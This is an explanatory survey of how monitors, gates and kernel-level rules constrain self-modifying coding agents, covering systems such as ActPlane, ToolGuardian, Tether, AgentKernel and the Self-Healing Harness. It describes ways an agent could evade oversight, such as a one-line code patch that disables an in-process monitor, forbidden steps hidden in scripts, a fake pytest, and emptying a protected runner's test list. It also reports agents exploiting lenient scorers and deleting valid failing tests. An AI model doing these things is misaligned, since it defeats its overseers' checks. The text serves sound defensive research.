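Some frameworks make new tools very easy to add. In *OpenSage* (2026), an agent writes a tool's code and a description, and the software checks the description and adds the tool to the active set. The agent can also modify existing tools. The gateway in *CacheRouter* (2026) registers generated skills automatically but keeps them off the main model's tool list, so that the start of each prompt stays the same and the provider can reuse earlier computation. An owner whose rules list tools by name would have to keep those rules up to date as tools and skills are added or modified.

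### Forbidding or approving new tools

The simplest rule is to forbid new tools, but this gives up much of the benefit of self-modification. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), creating tools is most valuable when it turns a one-time solution into a reusable procedure. A complete ban is hardly possible for a coding agent, since its job is to write and run programs. Even an ordinary test run executes code the agent has just edited.

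Alternatively, someone can approve each tool before it is used. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated world of many agents, an agent can write a tool and propose it through the world's governance system. Once the tool is approved, every agent can use it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a registry in which a privileged component classifies each newly discovered tool before use. Each tool's entry records its side effects, the resources it may access and whether a person must approve calls to it.

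A registry like this could fix the vocabulary. If the entry for finish.sh records that the script commits, the monitor can treat "run finish.sh" as a commit and apply the old rule. But the entry has to be right, and it describes only the version that somebody examined. The registry could store a hash of the script, as Kaptein and colleagues do for a whole agent, and require a new approval when the hash changes. The hash has to cover everything the tool runs, because if finish.sh calls a second script, the agent could otherwise change that script without changing the hash of finish.sh.

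### Inspecting code before it runs

A program can do some of this examination. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes CUGA, an IBM agent that scans generated code for calls to particular tools before running it. If it finds one, it pauses until a person approves. In the paper's demonstration, a user makes a destructive request in words that get past a filter on requests. The agent generates code to drop a database, and the scan stops it before the code runs.

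This scan would find the commit in finish.sh if the script calls a listed tool by its listed name. But because it looks for names, it has the same vocabulary problem. The published tests of CUGA measure how many tasks the agent completes with and without its rules, not how often the scan misses a call.

Other inspectors look at what the code can do. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies 29 checks to the parsed structure of programs written by a language model. Six are security checks for things like imports, file access and functions that execute text as code. In one series of revisions, a security check raised warnings from the seventh version onwards because it didn't recognise names defined in nested helper functions.

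Takashita goes further by following the call graph, a map of which functions in a program can call which others. The tool compares every path through the graph with a declared list of what each part may reach. For finish.sh, such a check would look for any path from the script to something that records a commit, even through several helpers. In a trading application with eight planted violations, the check caught all eight, while the earlier list of forbidden strings caught two. Takashita wrote the tool, built the application and planted the violations, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration of how the methods differ than as a measurement of the difference.

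Some code is hard to analyse, for instance because it assembles a command while it runs. *ACaM* (2026), a system that works out an agent's capabilities from its source code, reports such code as unanalysable instead of clean. Conventional analysis answers the questions it can, and a language model answers the rest but cannot overrule a fact the analysis has established. Refusing to run unanalysable code brings the check closer to soundness but also rejects some harmless scripts. ACaM examines an agent before deployment, so the owner of a self-modifying agent would have to repeat the analysis whenever the agent saves new code.

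### Comparing what a tool declares with what it does

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, combine inspection with trial runs. They gather evidence about a tool at four levels, each adding to the last:

1. The tool's description and documentation state what it is meant to do.
2. A record of its system calls shows, for example, that it opened files or a network connection.
3. A trial run with imitation services shows effects in more detail, such as which data it read and what it sent.
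4. Analysis of the source code finds behaviour that did not occur in the trial.

ToolGuardian turns this evidence into facts and applies rules written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver works out which conclusions follow from a set of facts and rules. For the coding agent, a simplified specification in this style could be:

```
mismatch(T, E) :- observed(T, E), not declared(T, E).
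deny(T) :- mismatch(T, commit).
admit(T) :- tool(T), not deny(T).
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The first line derives a mismatch if tool T produced effect E without declaring it. The second line rejects any tool that makes a commit without declaring it. So if the description of finish.sh mentions only formatting but the trial run produces a commit, the solver rejects the tool.

The word "not" in the third line means "it does not follow that", so the solver admits every tool it finds no reason to reject, and treats unobserved effects as nonexistent. ToolGuardian's own example admission rules take the same form. If finish.sh commits only when all files are properly formatted, and the files in the trial are not, the trial shows no commit and the tool passes. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that a trial can miss some branches, which is why they add source analysis.

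The test used 16 tools. Eight were benign, and the other eight were versions of real open-source tools that kept the original descriptions but contained hidden malicious code.

| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected | Benign tools admitted with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Adding system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
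| Adding a trial run | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Adding source analysis | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Given only the tools' descriptions, the rules rejected as many benign tools as malicious ones. Adding evidence about behaviour improved the results considerably, but the rules never admitted a benign tool without restrictions. Source analysis exposed one more malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two benign ones. One was a terminal controller, which can start processes, run code and capture the screen. A coding agent's own tools would often have similar capabilities.

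The logic made little difference to accuracy. Ravindran and Deochake gave the same facts to a hand-written Python program and to a language model. With evidence from the trial run, the logic, the program and the model each judged 14 of the 16 tools correctly. The logic adds rules that people can read and check, and its decisions are the same every time, though Ravindran and Deochake point out that a deterministic decision can still be wrong.

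ToolGuardian also checks combinations of calls while the agent works. In one case, the rules allow both a database tool and a tool for updating GitHub projects, but block an update that follows a read of sensitive records. In a test of 20 scenarios, eight of which involved combinations of calls, all three methods judged every scenario correctly. The scenarios were designed together with the rules, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

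The agent wrote none of the tools in the test. When an agent writes its own tools, it also writes their declarations. An agent that declares every effect a tool could have will never cause a mismatch, so the owner needs a second rule about which effects a tool may declare.

### How ActPlane turns a rule into a kernel check

A monitor in the operating system does not have to predict what a script will do. ActPlane, the system that Zheng and colleagues built after their survey of instruction files, applies rules when a process starts another program, touches a file or opens a connection. It does so whichever tool set the process off. In the style of ActPlane, the commit rule for a project in Python could read:

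```
source AGENT = exec "codex"

rule tested-commits:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
      since write "src/**"
  because "Run the tests before committing."
```

The first line attaches the label AGENT to any process that starts as Codex. The rule applies when a process with this label starts Git with the argument "commit", unless the test runner pytest has ended with exit code 0 (the usual sign of success) since the last write to the source folder. The harness passes the text after "because" to the model.

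A "kill" rule ends the process after the operation happens. Here the operation is the start of Git, so the kernel has to end Git before Git records the commit. A "block" rule refuses the operation before it happens, and a "notify" rule allows it and sends the model a message.

When the agent runs finish.sh, Codex starts a shell, the shell runs the script and the script starts Git. Each process inherits the labels of the one that started it. Git therefore carries the label AGENT, and the rule applies to it as if the agent had requested the commit directly.

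Labels also travel through files. Suppose a second rule gives the label SECRET to the project's secrets file. A process that reads the file acquires the label and passes it to every file it writes, and any process that reads one of those files acquires it too. The kernel can then block any process with the label from opening a network connection.

ActPlane stores each set of labels as a 64-bit number with one bit per label. If AGENT is 0001 and SECRET is 0010 (leaving out the other 60 bits), then an agent process that reads the secrets file gets:

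0001 OR 0010 = 0011

The kernel can apply the network rule by testing whether the second bit is 1, without searching the session's history.

A compiler translates the rules into compact tables. ActPlane reads the tables with eBPF, a mechanism for attaching small programs to fixed points in the Linux kernel. These programs run when a process starts or ends, when it opens, reads, writes or deletes a file, and when it makes a connection. At each event, they update the labels, check the rules and carry out the action specified by any matching rule.

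The kernel never removes a label by itself, so a process that has read the secrets file stays cut off from the network. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process without the inherited labels. This works only if the agent can't start such a process itself, because otherwise it could remove any label.

### The compliance benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules from real projects, chosen from those that an operating system could enforce. For each rule, a coding agent produced two runs that complied and three that broke it, for a total of 190 runs. In one of the three violations, the agent broke the rule with a direct tool call. In another, it put the forbidden step in a script that it wrote and ran later. In the third, it hid the step in a supporting file behind a command that looked harmless.

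The researchers replayed each run and let a second agent, based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, continue for up to five steps. The same model then judged whether the outcome was correct. They compared ActPlane with three alternatives: a language model that reviews each tool call, text patterns applied to tool calls, and FIDES, which tracks data labels at the level of tool calls. They also ran ActPlane with its explanations to the model turned off.

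| System | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly disturbed, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviewing each call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

The three alternatives scored little better than a system that never intervened, which would get the 76 compliant runs right and score 40 percent. They performed about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but detected almost none of the hidden ones, whereas ActPlane still detected many. This supports the central claim that tool-call monitors miss what happens inside scripts.

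The figure of 86 may include violations that ActPlane did not prevent, because the judge's instructions also accept a notification as correct handling if the agent learns of the violation and could try to comply. About two thirds of the rule clauses that a model wrote for the full set of 607 enforceable rules only notify the agent. The same instructions make the comparison with the silent version less informative than it looks. Without explanations, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations (75.4 percent instead of 77.2), but an agent that receives a bare denial is less likely to know which rule it broke.

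ActPlane also disturbed 18 of the 76 compliant runs, or 24 percent. In 17 of these, a model had translated the rule too broadly. Other translations were too narrow and missed violations. When Zheng and colleagues showed the translating model its 28 failures and let it revise the rules once, it fixed 26 of them. They tested the revised rules on the same 28 runs, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

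Repeating the test with a DeepSeek model instead of Qwen gave almost the same overall score, 77.4 percent. In a separate test on 21 coding tasks, ActPlane raised the scores for the user's specific requests and for implementation and testing by nearly ten points each, but raised the compliance score by only 2.8 points.

### The safety benchmark

In each of OpenAgentSafety's 361 tasks, an agent works as an office or personal assistant and can carry out its instructions only by causing harm, such as sending out passwords, wiping a system's settings or tampering with financial records. Before the agent started each task, a model read the task description to write ActPlane rules. The model found nothing the operating system could enforce in 58 tasks and wrote rules for the other 303.

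Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the harmful operation in 78 of these (74 percent). It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

The test favours ActPlane in one respect. The descriptions ask for the harmful action and often name the file or command involved, so the model that wrote the rules had a good idea of what to forbid. If an agent has picked up a bad habit from its own notes, the user's request won't mention it. Rules written for each task would be least useful in that case, although a fixed rule about password files would still apply.

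The 28 misses fall into three groups. In the first, the harm was a message in the conversation and left no trace in the operating system. In the second, the agent wrote harmful text into a file, and ActPlane does not examine file contents. In the third, the agent changed something inside another service, such as by uploading to a file server or editing a database. The rules named the right kind of harm in this third group, but the agent caused it by a route that ActPlane's kernel programs don't observe.

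### What ActPlane costs and leaves out

The checks add little overhead. With 32 rules, a replay of recorded agent work took 1.9 percent longer, and compiling the Linux kernel, which constantly starts processes and opens files, took 6.5 percent longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4 percent. Opening a file with that many rules took about 13 microseconds instead of 0.6, but a single model call takes several seconds. No rule fired in any of these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a block.

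Zheng and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel, leaks through side channels, and anything that depends on the contents of files. They also exclude equivalent operations. For example, a rule about starting Git does not match a different program that does the same job, though that program's file writes and connections remain visible to the kernel.

This last exclusion matters most for an agent that makes its own tools. ActPlane solves the mediation problem for finish.sh, because every process passes through the kernel. But the commit rule still names a program, so part of the vocabulary problem remains. An owner can name an effect instead, by forbidding untested writes to the folder where Git keeps the project's history. That rule would cover any program that commits, but it would also block harmless operations, because Git writes to the same folder when it downloads a colleague's changes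 or switches branches.

*Tether* relies less on names. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back any network requests, and translates the system calls it observes into 11 abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload". If the rules permit all the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards them. Tether therefore applies the same rules to a file-copying program the agent wrote itself as to any other copy.

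In one of Tether's examples, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and denies the second because the copying changed the file's label. On two sets of recorded work by coding agents, Tether blocked all the attacks whose actions it could trace, and wrongly blocked 2.3 percent of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0 percent in the other. This result excludes attacks through services Tether doesn't trace, such as databases, and attacks whose harm lies only in their meaning. According to the paper, no formal monitor can prevent the second kind without making the agent less useful.

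### Identical events, different intentions

Rules closer to the operating system leave fewer gaps, because a script must go through the kernel to do anything. But the kernel has little information about why the agent acts. It can detect that a process deleted a file, whereas a monitor of tool calls may also have the user's request and the agent's stated plan.

Suppose a shop has changed its refund rules, and a user asks the coding agent to update the program. One old test still checks the previous rules. The user says it is obsolete and tells the agent to delete it if it fails. The following happens:

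1. The agent edits the refund code.
2. The tests run, and one fails.
3. The agent deletes the file with the failing test.
4. The tests run again, and all pass.
5. The agent commits.

Now suppose the test is still valid and fails because the agent has introduced a bug. The agent deletes the test because it has learned that this is the quickest way to a passing run. Every event is the same as in the first case, including the file names, but this commit puts a bug into the shop's program, whereas the first was what the user asked for.

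A deterministic monitor that receives only the sequence of system events must give the same verdict whenever that sequence is the same. The sequence is the same in both cases here, so the monitor must either allow both deletions or block both. In the upload example, Tether could use the different histories of the two commands. Better labels wouldn't help here because the histories are identical too.

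Ravindran and Deochake make the same point about networks. When a record of system calls includes a connection, the record alone may not be enough to tell whether a tool was using a service normally or secretly transferring data.

A monitor that can read the conversation could distinguish the two deletions, but it would have to interpret ordinary language. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts this with the kernel, where a formal rule gives a definite answer for each system call in a fixed time. It finds that current guardrails for prompts and answers use language models as classifiers, which makes enforcement probabilistic. The conversation therefore holds the most information about purpose but is the layer a monitor can judge least reliably.

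One way around this is to write down the purpose before the agent starts, in terms the kernel can apply. *ContractWarden* (2026) turns a human-authorised contract into kernel rules for a particular task. In the refund example, the user could authorise the deletion of that one test file, and the kernel would block the deletion of any other. This works when the user knows in advance which test is obsolete. If nobody knows until the tests run, a rule can require approval at that point, but the user then has to rely on the agent's explanation of why the test failed.

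## Who can change the specification or the monitor while the agent runs?

How firmly a rule binds a self-modifying agent depends on where the monitor runs and who may change its rules. An agent that can edit its harness can delete a rule there, but it cannot delete the same rule from the operating system's kernel.

### Where the monitor runs

Suppose the coding agent's monitor is a Python library that the harness loads when it starts. The library and the harness then share one process and one area of memory, and code in that process can change other code there. If the harness also loads the agent's saved tools into this process, a tool needs only one line to switch the monitor off:

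```
monitor.check = lambda call: "allow"
```

Code that runs in the same process as the check can replace the function that checks tool calls with one that always returns "allow". A shell command runs in its own process, so it can't do this directly. But it may be able to edit the library file that contains the function, and the change takes effect when the harness next starts.

| Where the monitor runs | What the agent would have to do to disable it |
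|---|---|
| In the harness's process, as a library | Run a line of code in that process, or edit a file the harness loads |
| In a separate process under the same user account | Stop the process or edit its files |
| Under another account, or in a gateway on another machine | Find a flaw in the monitor or obtain the owner's credentials |
| In the operating system's kernel | Obtain administrator rights or find a flaw in the kernel |

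Separation helps only if the agent can't bypass the monitor. If the agent can read a file containing the password for the shared repository, it can push without sending the gateway a request. When only the gateway holds the password, every push has to go through the gateway, so crashing it doesn't help the agent push.

### AgentKernel and Microsoft's toolkit

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for an external monitor on similar grounds. If a safety check is part of the model's prompt, one prompt injection can both defeat the check and cause the harmful action. They therefore treat the model, the harness and the tools as untrusted. In their design, the agent can reach models, tools and stored data only through three interfaces, which a separate security kernel controls. The kernel also keeps the agent's private key and signs the record of the agent's actions, so the agent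 can't forge that record.

Zou and colleagues criticise several existing products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for leaving the monitor within the agent's reach. The toolkit includes an engine that evaluates rules in Cedar and other formats, which Microsoft (2026) describes as "the kernel for AI agents". According to Zou and colleagues, this engine runs in the same process as the agent, so a compromised agent could alter the rules in memory, skip the check or call a tool directly.

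In documentation quoted by Zou and colleagues, Microsoft describes the toolkit as offering "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". A guide to the product, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, also reports that enforcement runs in Python middleware and that the documentation recommends separate containers for agents that need stronger isolation. The criticism therefore concerns a limit that Microsoft states openly, although the word "kernel" in the announcement could mislead a customer. A container doesn't remove this limit if the agent and the rule engine share it, because it then protects the host machine from the agent but doesn't protect the engine.

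A similar objection applies to AgentKernel. Zou and colleagues allow an owner to install it as a library inside the agent's software, and say the guarantee still holds because the agent has no other credentials for its models and tools. But code in the same process could read credentials from the library's memory. The guarantee would hold only if a separate process held the key and credentials and made the decisions.

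The trusted computing base is also large. It includes the service that issues agents' identities, the security kernel, parts of the operating system, and two language models that judge inputs and actions. Zou and colleagues have postponed formal proofs and have not yet measured speed or security under realistic workloads. They give good reasons for putting the monitor outside the agent, but little evidence about how well their system works.

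### Changes that only add restrictions

Even a protected rule can go out of date. If the coding agent's project replaces the test runner pytest with a different program, the commit rule still names pytest, so the monitor blocks every commit even when the tests pass. Or the agent might create a folder of customer data halfway through a task and want to keep a sub-agent out of it. The owner couldn't have written a rule for that folder in advance.

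The agent can safely make the second change itself, because it only forbids more. This is the one-way principle: an agent may add restrictions to itself and its sub-agents, but may never loosen the ones it has inherited. If *old* is the set of traces that the specification allowed before the change and *new* the set it allows afterwards, the principle requires:

*new* ⊆ *old*

If no trace in *old* violates a given safety property, no trace in *new* does either, so the owner doesn't need to know why the agent wanted the restriction. Zheng and colleagues cite precedents from operating systems, Landlock and Capsicum, which let a program permanently give up some of its own access.

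AgentKernel applies the same idea to permissions from several sources. The agent may do only what its developer, its operator and the current situation all allow:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(situation)

Suppose the developer allows editing, testing and pushing, the operator allows editing, testing and installing packages, and the situation allows all four actions. The agent may then only edit and test, because those are the only actions all three allow. If the system combined the permissions by union instead, one careless grant would let the agent push.

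When the agent starts a sub-agent, the kernel checks that the sub-agent's permissions are within the parent's signed permissions. The sub-agent's permissions expire no later than the parent's, and revoking the parent revokes every agent below it. An operator can't mistakenly grant more than the developer signed for, but the check won't catch a developer's grant that is too broad.

The one-way principle protects prohibitions but not duties. For example, a rule may require that a passing test run eventually follow every edit. The principle lets the agent forbid itself to run tests, because that only adds a restriction, but the agent can then no longer meet the rule. To protect such duties, the owner has to exempt the necessary actions from the agent's own restrictions.

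The principle also doesn't help with the outdated commit rule. Replacing pytest with the new test runner in the rule forbids some commits the old rule allowed and allows some it forbade, so someone with more authority than the agent has to approve the change.

### ActPlane's levels of authority

ActPlane, which applies rules in the Linux kernel, assigns authority by time. Any rule loaded before the agent starts has higher authority, whether a person or another model wrote it. The agent can then add rules of its own. Each agent or sub-agent can have a domain, which covers its process and that process's descendants. A domain's rules are:

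*rules(D)* = *rules(parent of D)* ∪ *local(D)*

Two sub-agents with the same parent therefore share the parent's rules, but neither has to follow the other's local rules.

The agent adds a rule by submitting a compiled change to a checker in the kernel. For each domain, the kernel stores a number whose bits each stand for one inherited rule. The checker rejects any change that would clear one of these bits or weaken an inherited rule's effect, for example from "block" to "notify".

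An addition can also loosen a specification if an inherited rule has an exception. Suppose the owner's rule blocks any process from deploying the program unless the process carries the label REVIEWED. If the agent could attach that label to its own processes, it would escape the rule without deleting anything. The checker therefore rejects new labels that would satisfy an inherited exception.

A checker that reviews changes to the specification can't stop the agent from satisfying an exception through an ordinary action. For example, the agent can name an empty program pytest and run it before it commits. This doesn't change the specification, so the checker has nothing to reject.

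ActPlane's checker refuses any edit to an inherited rule, including one that makes it stricter. A gate that compares the old and new rules with a solver, as AWS does for Cedar, could be more flexible. Suppose the agent may push only to the branch "agent-work" and proposes to limit itself to pushes of at most 20 files. The solver finds no push that the new rule allows and the old one forbids, so the gate can accept the change automatically. If the agent mistakenly joins the two conditions with "or" instead of "and", the new rule allows a push of three files to "main". The solver finds that push, and the gate rejects the change. For rules about the order of actions, a program can similarly check whether a new finite automaton allows only traces that the old one allowed.

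In ActPlane's tests on 21 coding tasks, an agent submitted 110 rule changes, about five per task, while it or a sub-agent worked. This suggests that agents can use the mechanism. But the agent was cooperating, so the tests don't show how well the checker would withstand a deliberate attempt to loosen a rule. Zheng and colleagues also leave to future work fuller support for adding rules about order, such as the commit rule, during a run.

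They place the compiler outside the trusted computing base, arguing that its bugs can weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems too optimistic, since the same compiler translates the inherited rules before the agent starts. A mistranslated prohibition would be wrong from the start, however well it was protected from the agent.

### The Self-Healing Harness

Some designs let an agent propose any change to its instructions but prevent it from changing the test for accepting those proposals. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. Their agent writes what they call rules, which are plain-language instructions that the model may fail to follow and that no monitor enforces.

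When the agent's scores stall or fall during a task, the harness records the problem in a workspace outside the conversation. The agent reads the record and writes an instruction meant to keep the problem from recurring. It can edit this workspace, but its tools give it no access to the program that scores its work, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of accepted changes.

The gate replays up to three earlier sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two sessions in which some things went well. Let Δⱼ(*s*) be the change in score *j* when the agent repeats session *s* with the new instruction, and let *t* be the score that the instruction is supposed to improve. Scores run from 0 to 1. The gate accepts the instruction if:

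- Δₜ(*s*) ≥ 0.05 for at least one of the failed sessions, and
- Δⱼ(*s*) > −0.05 for every score in every replayed session.

Suppose the coding agent gives itself an instruction to retry every failed command three times. The instruction raises its score for completing the task from 0.40 to 0.70 in a session that had failed, but lowers its score for using tools correctly from 0.90 to 0.80 in a session that had gone well. The gate rejects the instruction because of that drop, despite the large improvement in the failed session.

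In 16 runs with four models on office, terminal and customer service tasks, the agents proposed 2,306 instructions and the gate accepted 1,244. Replay caused 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these, or 55 percent, the instruction helped with the failure that prompted it but made something else worse. An agent that kept every instruction that helped with the immediate failure would have kept all 211. The true number of harmful proposals may be higher, because two protected sessions can reveal only some of the damage.

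The evidence that the gate improves performance is much weaker. Agents with the harness had a higher average task score in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. In the larger of these two, on 166 office tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues also didn't test agents that adopted their own instructions without a gate, so any benefit could come from the instructions rather than the gate.

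Replay wasn't possible on the terminal tasks because each test would have required rebuilding the whole environment. For those tasks, the gate only checked whether the failure became less frequent in the next three sessions, and it used no protected sessions. It rejected nothing in those four runs.

Instructions that each passed the test could still do harm together. In one series of office tasks, the average number of active instructions grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last. Over the same period, the agent went from scoring 0.017 above its unmodified counterpart to 0.016 below it. The instructions may have contradicted each other or distracted the model, but the data are not enough to tell which. The harness also replays stored cases with all active instructions in force, but that test can miss a small decline spread across many new tasks.

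A proposed instruction may also influence the agent while the gate is still evaluating it, since a forward trial can only measure an instruction that is in use. This is tolerable if the worst outcome is a lower score, but it would be a poor way to test an instruction that might lead the agent to delete a database. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the gate, and they claim only to protect measured performance, not safety in general.

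### MetaAct's templates

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the form of each change. Its agents learn enforceable rules from failed runs. The model chooses one of six templates and fills in the details, and a fixed compiler turns the result into a check on actions, so the model can't write the enforcing code itself.

One template requires one kind of action to come before another. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, the agent must select the thermometer before the object it wants to measure, because the wrong order can end the task immediately. After a failure, the model fills in the template with "thermometer" and "object", and the compiled check removes the object from the available choices until the agent selects the thermometer.

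Before the check is used, a program applies it to recorded runs. The check must block at least one action in 30 percent or more of the failed runs, and at most 10 percent of the actions in successful ones. A third threshold limits how many useful actions it may block. The program can work out directly whether the check would have blocked a recorded action, so no model has to run again. In an early experiment, the model had no successful runs to learn from, and its rules wrongly blocked at least one action in 61.4 percent of successful runs.

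The share of ScienceWorld runs with a violation fell from 70 percent to zero, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop, it fell from 40 percent to 1 percent. Giving the model the same lessons as text left the rates at 70 and 39 percent. Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the learned checks themselves, so a rate near zero is almost guaranteed. Task scores also rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points, which is better evidence that the rules were useful.

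A new MetaAct check can only remove actions, so adding one follows the one-way principle. The templates limit the damage the model can do, but they also limit what it can learn. For example, the model could never learn a rule about secret data, however much experience it had, because none of the six templates could express one.

### The Infinity Machine's protected files

An agent that edits its own tools and prompts needs more freedom than six templates allow. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent whose files are divided into two sets. The agent may propose changes to the first set, which holds its prompts, tools, saved skills and notes, and even its procedure for proposing changes. It may not change the second set, which holds the scoring programs, hidden test data, budget and gate. Ganesan's principle is that the second set should include anything that would let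 the agent alter its own grade.

The gate first rejects any proposal that changes more than 12 files or alters even one byte of a protected file. The agent then has to perform about as well as before on two sets of tasks, and may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run. Agents also work in sandboxes that don't contain the protected files.

A byte comparison, like the hash of a saved script, misses changes to other files that the protected ones rely on. If a protected test runner reads its list of tests from an unprotected project file, the agent can empty the list, and the runner will report success.

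Ganesan reports only one attempt by the agent to adopt working notes it had written for itself, and the gate rejected the notes because of their cost. The system produced several new results in quantum information, but Ganesan writes that his manual changes to the harness were decisive for several of its results. The paper is therefore better evidence for how to draw the boundary than for what an agent can achieve by modifying itself within that boundary.

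### When the checker is wrong

An agent can defeat a checker without editing it. Ganesan reports that agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round of attempts. Protecting those programs from the agents also kept their flaws in place until a person corrected them.

In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, an agent writes the scoring program. The protected software tests the program on at least four cases with known answers, a second agent tries to fool it, and a third agent checks the final result without seeing the program. In one of three autonomous runs, the score still pointed the wrong way and none of the checks caught it.

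Tayebati and colleagues found a different error while developing their harness. The language model that scored their agent's work wrongly penalised it for calling the harness's own read-only tools. The model faulted the agent for these calls in 14 percent of the explanations they sampled, and 31 scores were unjustified zeros. After they clarified the model's instructions, the share fell to 0.17 percent, with one unjustified zero in 4,800 samples. An agent that learned from the original scores might have come to avoid the tools that reported its failures.

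They argue that such errors can't directly make a change permanent, because detecting a failure and accepting an instruction are separate steps. But the replay test uses many of the same scores, so a biased judge could still affect which instructions the gate accepts.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a robot's sensor-based check may miss part of what happened. If the check wrongly registers a firm grip, training can reinforce the faulty movement. Restoring the old software won't repair whatever the robot drops.

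Checkers also have to change, but the agent must never change them. When an owner corrects a checker, the changes it accepted earlier remain in force. The owner should then run the corrected checker on those changes, which requires keeping the original test cases and a record of why the gate accepted each change.

### The person who approves changes

A human reviewer may have information that the gate lacks, for example that the project has really replaced pytest or that a harmless-looking folder contains customer data. Ganesan's gate holds any improvement above 0.3 on its scale for human review. This is a sensible use of a reviewer's time, since a sudden large gain may mean that the agent has found a flaw in the scoring.

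People can't review every proposal, though. The Self-Healing Harness experiments produced 2,306 proposals, or about 144 per run. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 12 hours per run, and reviewing only those that passed the automatic test would take about six and a half. A hurried reviewer may also approve too much. People in Yan's study often approved actions that went beyond their instructions, and a rule change is usually harder to judge than a single purchase.

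For formal rules, the one-way principle can reduce this work. The gate can accept changes that only add restrictions, provided they don't block any duties, and send the rest to a person with an example of what each would newly allow. The gate can't compare plain-language instructions this way, so an owner may have to limit how many changes to them the agent can propose. Proposals that nobody has read should stay inactive. The agent will then keep making some mistakes it has already learned how to avoid, but a long queue won't cause changes to be accepted unread.

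Small changes can also add up. The Infinity Machine's gate allows each new version to cost 1.5 times as much as the current one, so five accepted changes could make the agent more than seven times as expensive. Permissions can expand in the same way if a reviewer compares each proposal only with the previous version. Comparing each proposal with the last fully reviewed specification would show all the permissions the agent has gained since then.

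## Can a change to the agent be proved safe before it is adopted?

A monitor can check a commit using only the request and the trace. Checking a change to the agent is harder, because the gate must account for everything the new version might do later, including in situations nobody has tried. A proof could cover those situations, unlike the tests that the Self-Healing Harness and the Infinity Machine use to decide whether to accept a change.

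### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility (how well it will do on average, measured by its own goals). The proofs start from axioms about the machine's hardware, code and environment. The machine can even replace the part of its code that searches for proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) calls it the canonical design for a gate that requires a proof.

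Suppose the coding agent wants to replace its file-search routine with a faster one. If it were a Gödel machine, it might prove that the new routine always returns the same results in less time. It could not prove what a new sentence in its own instructions would do, because nobody has axioms from which to derive a language model's response to it. Most self-modification today consists of changes of the second kind.

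A proof of benefit also depends on how the agent measures benefit. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies learners that adopt a change only with a proof that it immediately increases their utility, given the evidence they have. One learner divides points on a line into two classes with a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases the learner's utility. A polynomial of degree *d* can fit any labels on *d* + 1 points. With 20 randomly labelled examples, the learner could therefore reach degree 19 with a valid proof for each change, and classify every example correctly while doing no better than chance on new points.

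They show that a learner keeps its general guarantee of being able to learn from data only if the capacity of all the models it could reach has a fixed limit. Capacity is roughly the number of examples that a family of models can fit however they are labelled. Their gate therefore requires an improvement on separate validation data and caps capacity. The result assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is seldom true for a working agent.

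### Trusting a successor's proofs

Another difficulty arises when the successor also acts on proofs. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. It considers handing over to agent B, which is faster but follows the same rule in the same system. A can't check B's future actions one by one, because B will find proofs that A hasn't found. So A needs a general guarantee for every action *a*:

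if T proves "*a* is safe", then *a* is safe

This looks harmless, since A relies on T for everything else. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. With □P for "T proves P", it says:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

Löb's theorem applies to any standard system strong enough for basic arithmetic. It means A can prove the guarantee for an action only if A can already prove that the action is safe. A would have to find all of B's proofs in advance, and would then have little use for B. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

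If P is a contradiction, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, a Future of Life Institute summary of a research grant, explains that an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a harmful action is "safe", and that A cannot use T to rule out that T is inconsistent.

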